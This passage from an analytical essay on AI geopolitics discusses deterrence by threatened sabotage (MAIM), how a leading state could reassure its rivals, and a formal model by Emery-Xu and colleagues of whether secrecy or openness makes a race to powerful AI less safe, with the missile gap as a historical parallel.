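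Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They say that in most forecasts recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without ending a project, because even the threat of it would make a reckless rival spend money on protection and slow down. The first reply is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM would be stable. If neither side can see what the other is doing, a threat to attack at a certain point is hard to carry out correctly, whatever the cause of the poor visibility.

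### How belief affects the risk of attack

Patell and Guest discuss how the United States might persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find this very hard if a rival is sure that America is about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it. A real rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America is close to it, or that America would want to use it that way. It might also expect to catch up later. Each of these beliefs makes the rival easier to reassure.

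Doubt about an AI lead therefore weakens its deterrent effect but also makes a preventive attack less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival would lose 10 by launching a preventive attack, which would certainly end the American project. It would lose 100 if it were at America's mercy, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that America would use a decisive lead that way. If it thinks such a lead is 40% likely, it expects to lose 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8 by waiting, so it waits. If it thinks the lead is 90% likely, it expects to lose 18 by waiting, so it attacks. The same rise in belief that prevented the blockade now causes a worse attack. If reassurance then cuts the 20% to 10%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 9, and the rival waits.

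To provide that reassurance, Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, that the United States promise to respect other countries' sovereignty in how it uses any powerful AI it obtains. As with Israel's non-introduction formula, the United States could make this promise without revealing what it already has. But an aggressive government could make the same promise while it waited for its lead to grow, and later leaders might abandon the promise. Inspections or limits on the AI itself would be more convincing, but a government can't easily offer to open up a programme it refuses to discuss.

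Estimates of the risk vary widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Mazarr also thinks a sudden leap to dominance is unlikely, because he expects progress to come in small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make their societies and AI industries harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over trying to win the race.

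Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities. That would make an attack less likely to succeed, but it would also make it harder for China to tell whether America was being cautious or secretly preparing to race ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite formal research on arms programmes in which the estimated time until a weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of the programme does. If the leader in AI stays silent about its progress, its rivals have to estimate that time themselves.

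### Whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous

A rival that can't stop the leader may try to catch up by taking less care. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is itself the problem, because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up.

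Emery-Xu and colleagues built a formal model of this choice. Two states compete to develop a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state's research capability is drawn at random from a range known to both. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race falls in proportion to the safety it chooses.

The state with the better performance is more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal, and when it is very high, the slightest lead wins for certain. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the safety level the winner chose and otherwise causes the disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets a payoff between 0 and 1, which is smaller the more hostile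 the two states are.

The easiest version to follow is the one in which both states know each other's capability and decisiveness is extremely high. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Safety level it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
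| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

A leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win, while one that is barely ahead gives up almost all its safety to keep its lead. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

Now suppose each state knows only its own capability. Strong states are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones take more risks. Secrecy prevents the panic that would arise if two states could see they were evenly matched. But it also keeps a weak state racing that might have given up had it known how far behind it was.

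Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and safer when luck matters more. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with hostility at 0.9, the change comes at a decisiveness of 6. They also find that both states would be at least as safe if neither knew even its own capability, though no real government is likely to be that ignorant.

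The "missile gap" shows that an unproven lead can spur a rival to catch up. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would accept that they were behind. They believed they were, but they had no proof that the gap was too large to close, so they built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand.

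The model omits several things that matter for AI. Neither state can attack the other or steal its work, their capabilities stay fixed throughout the race, and the leader doesn't choose how much to reveal. The model still suggests that silence does most to prevent a reckless race when the leader is only slightly ahead and a slight lead is likely to be decisive. A leader in that position has the least to deter anyone with. If its lead is large, the model gives it a reason to let rivals see that lead.
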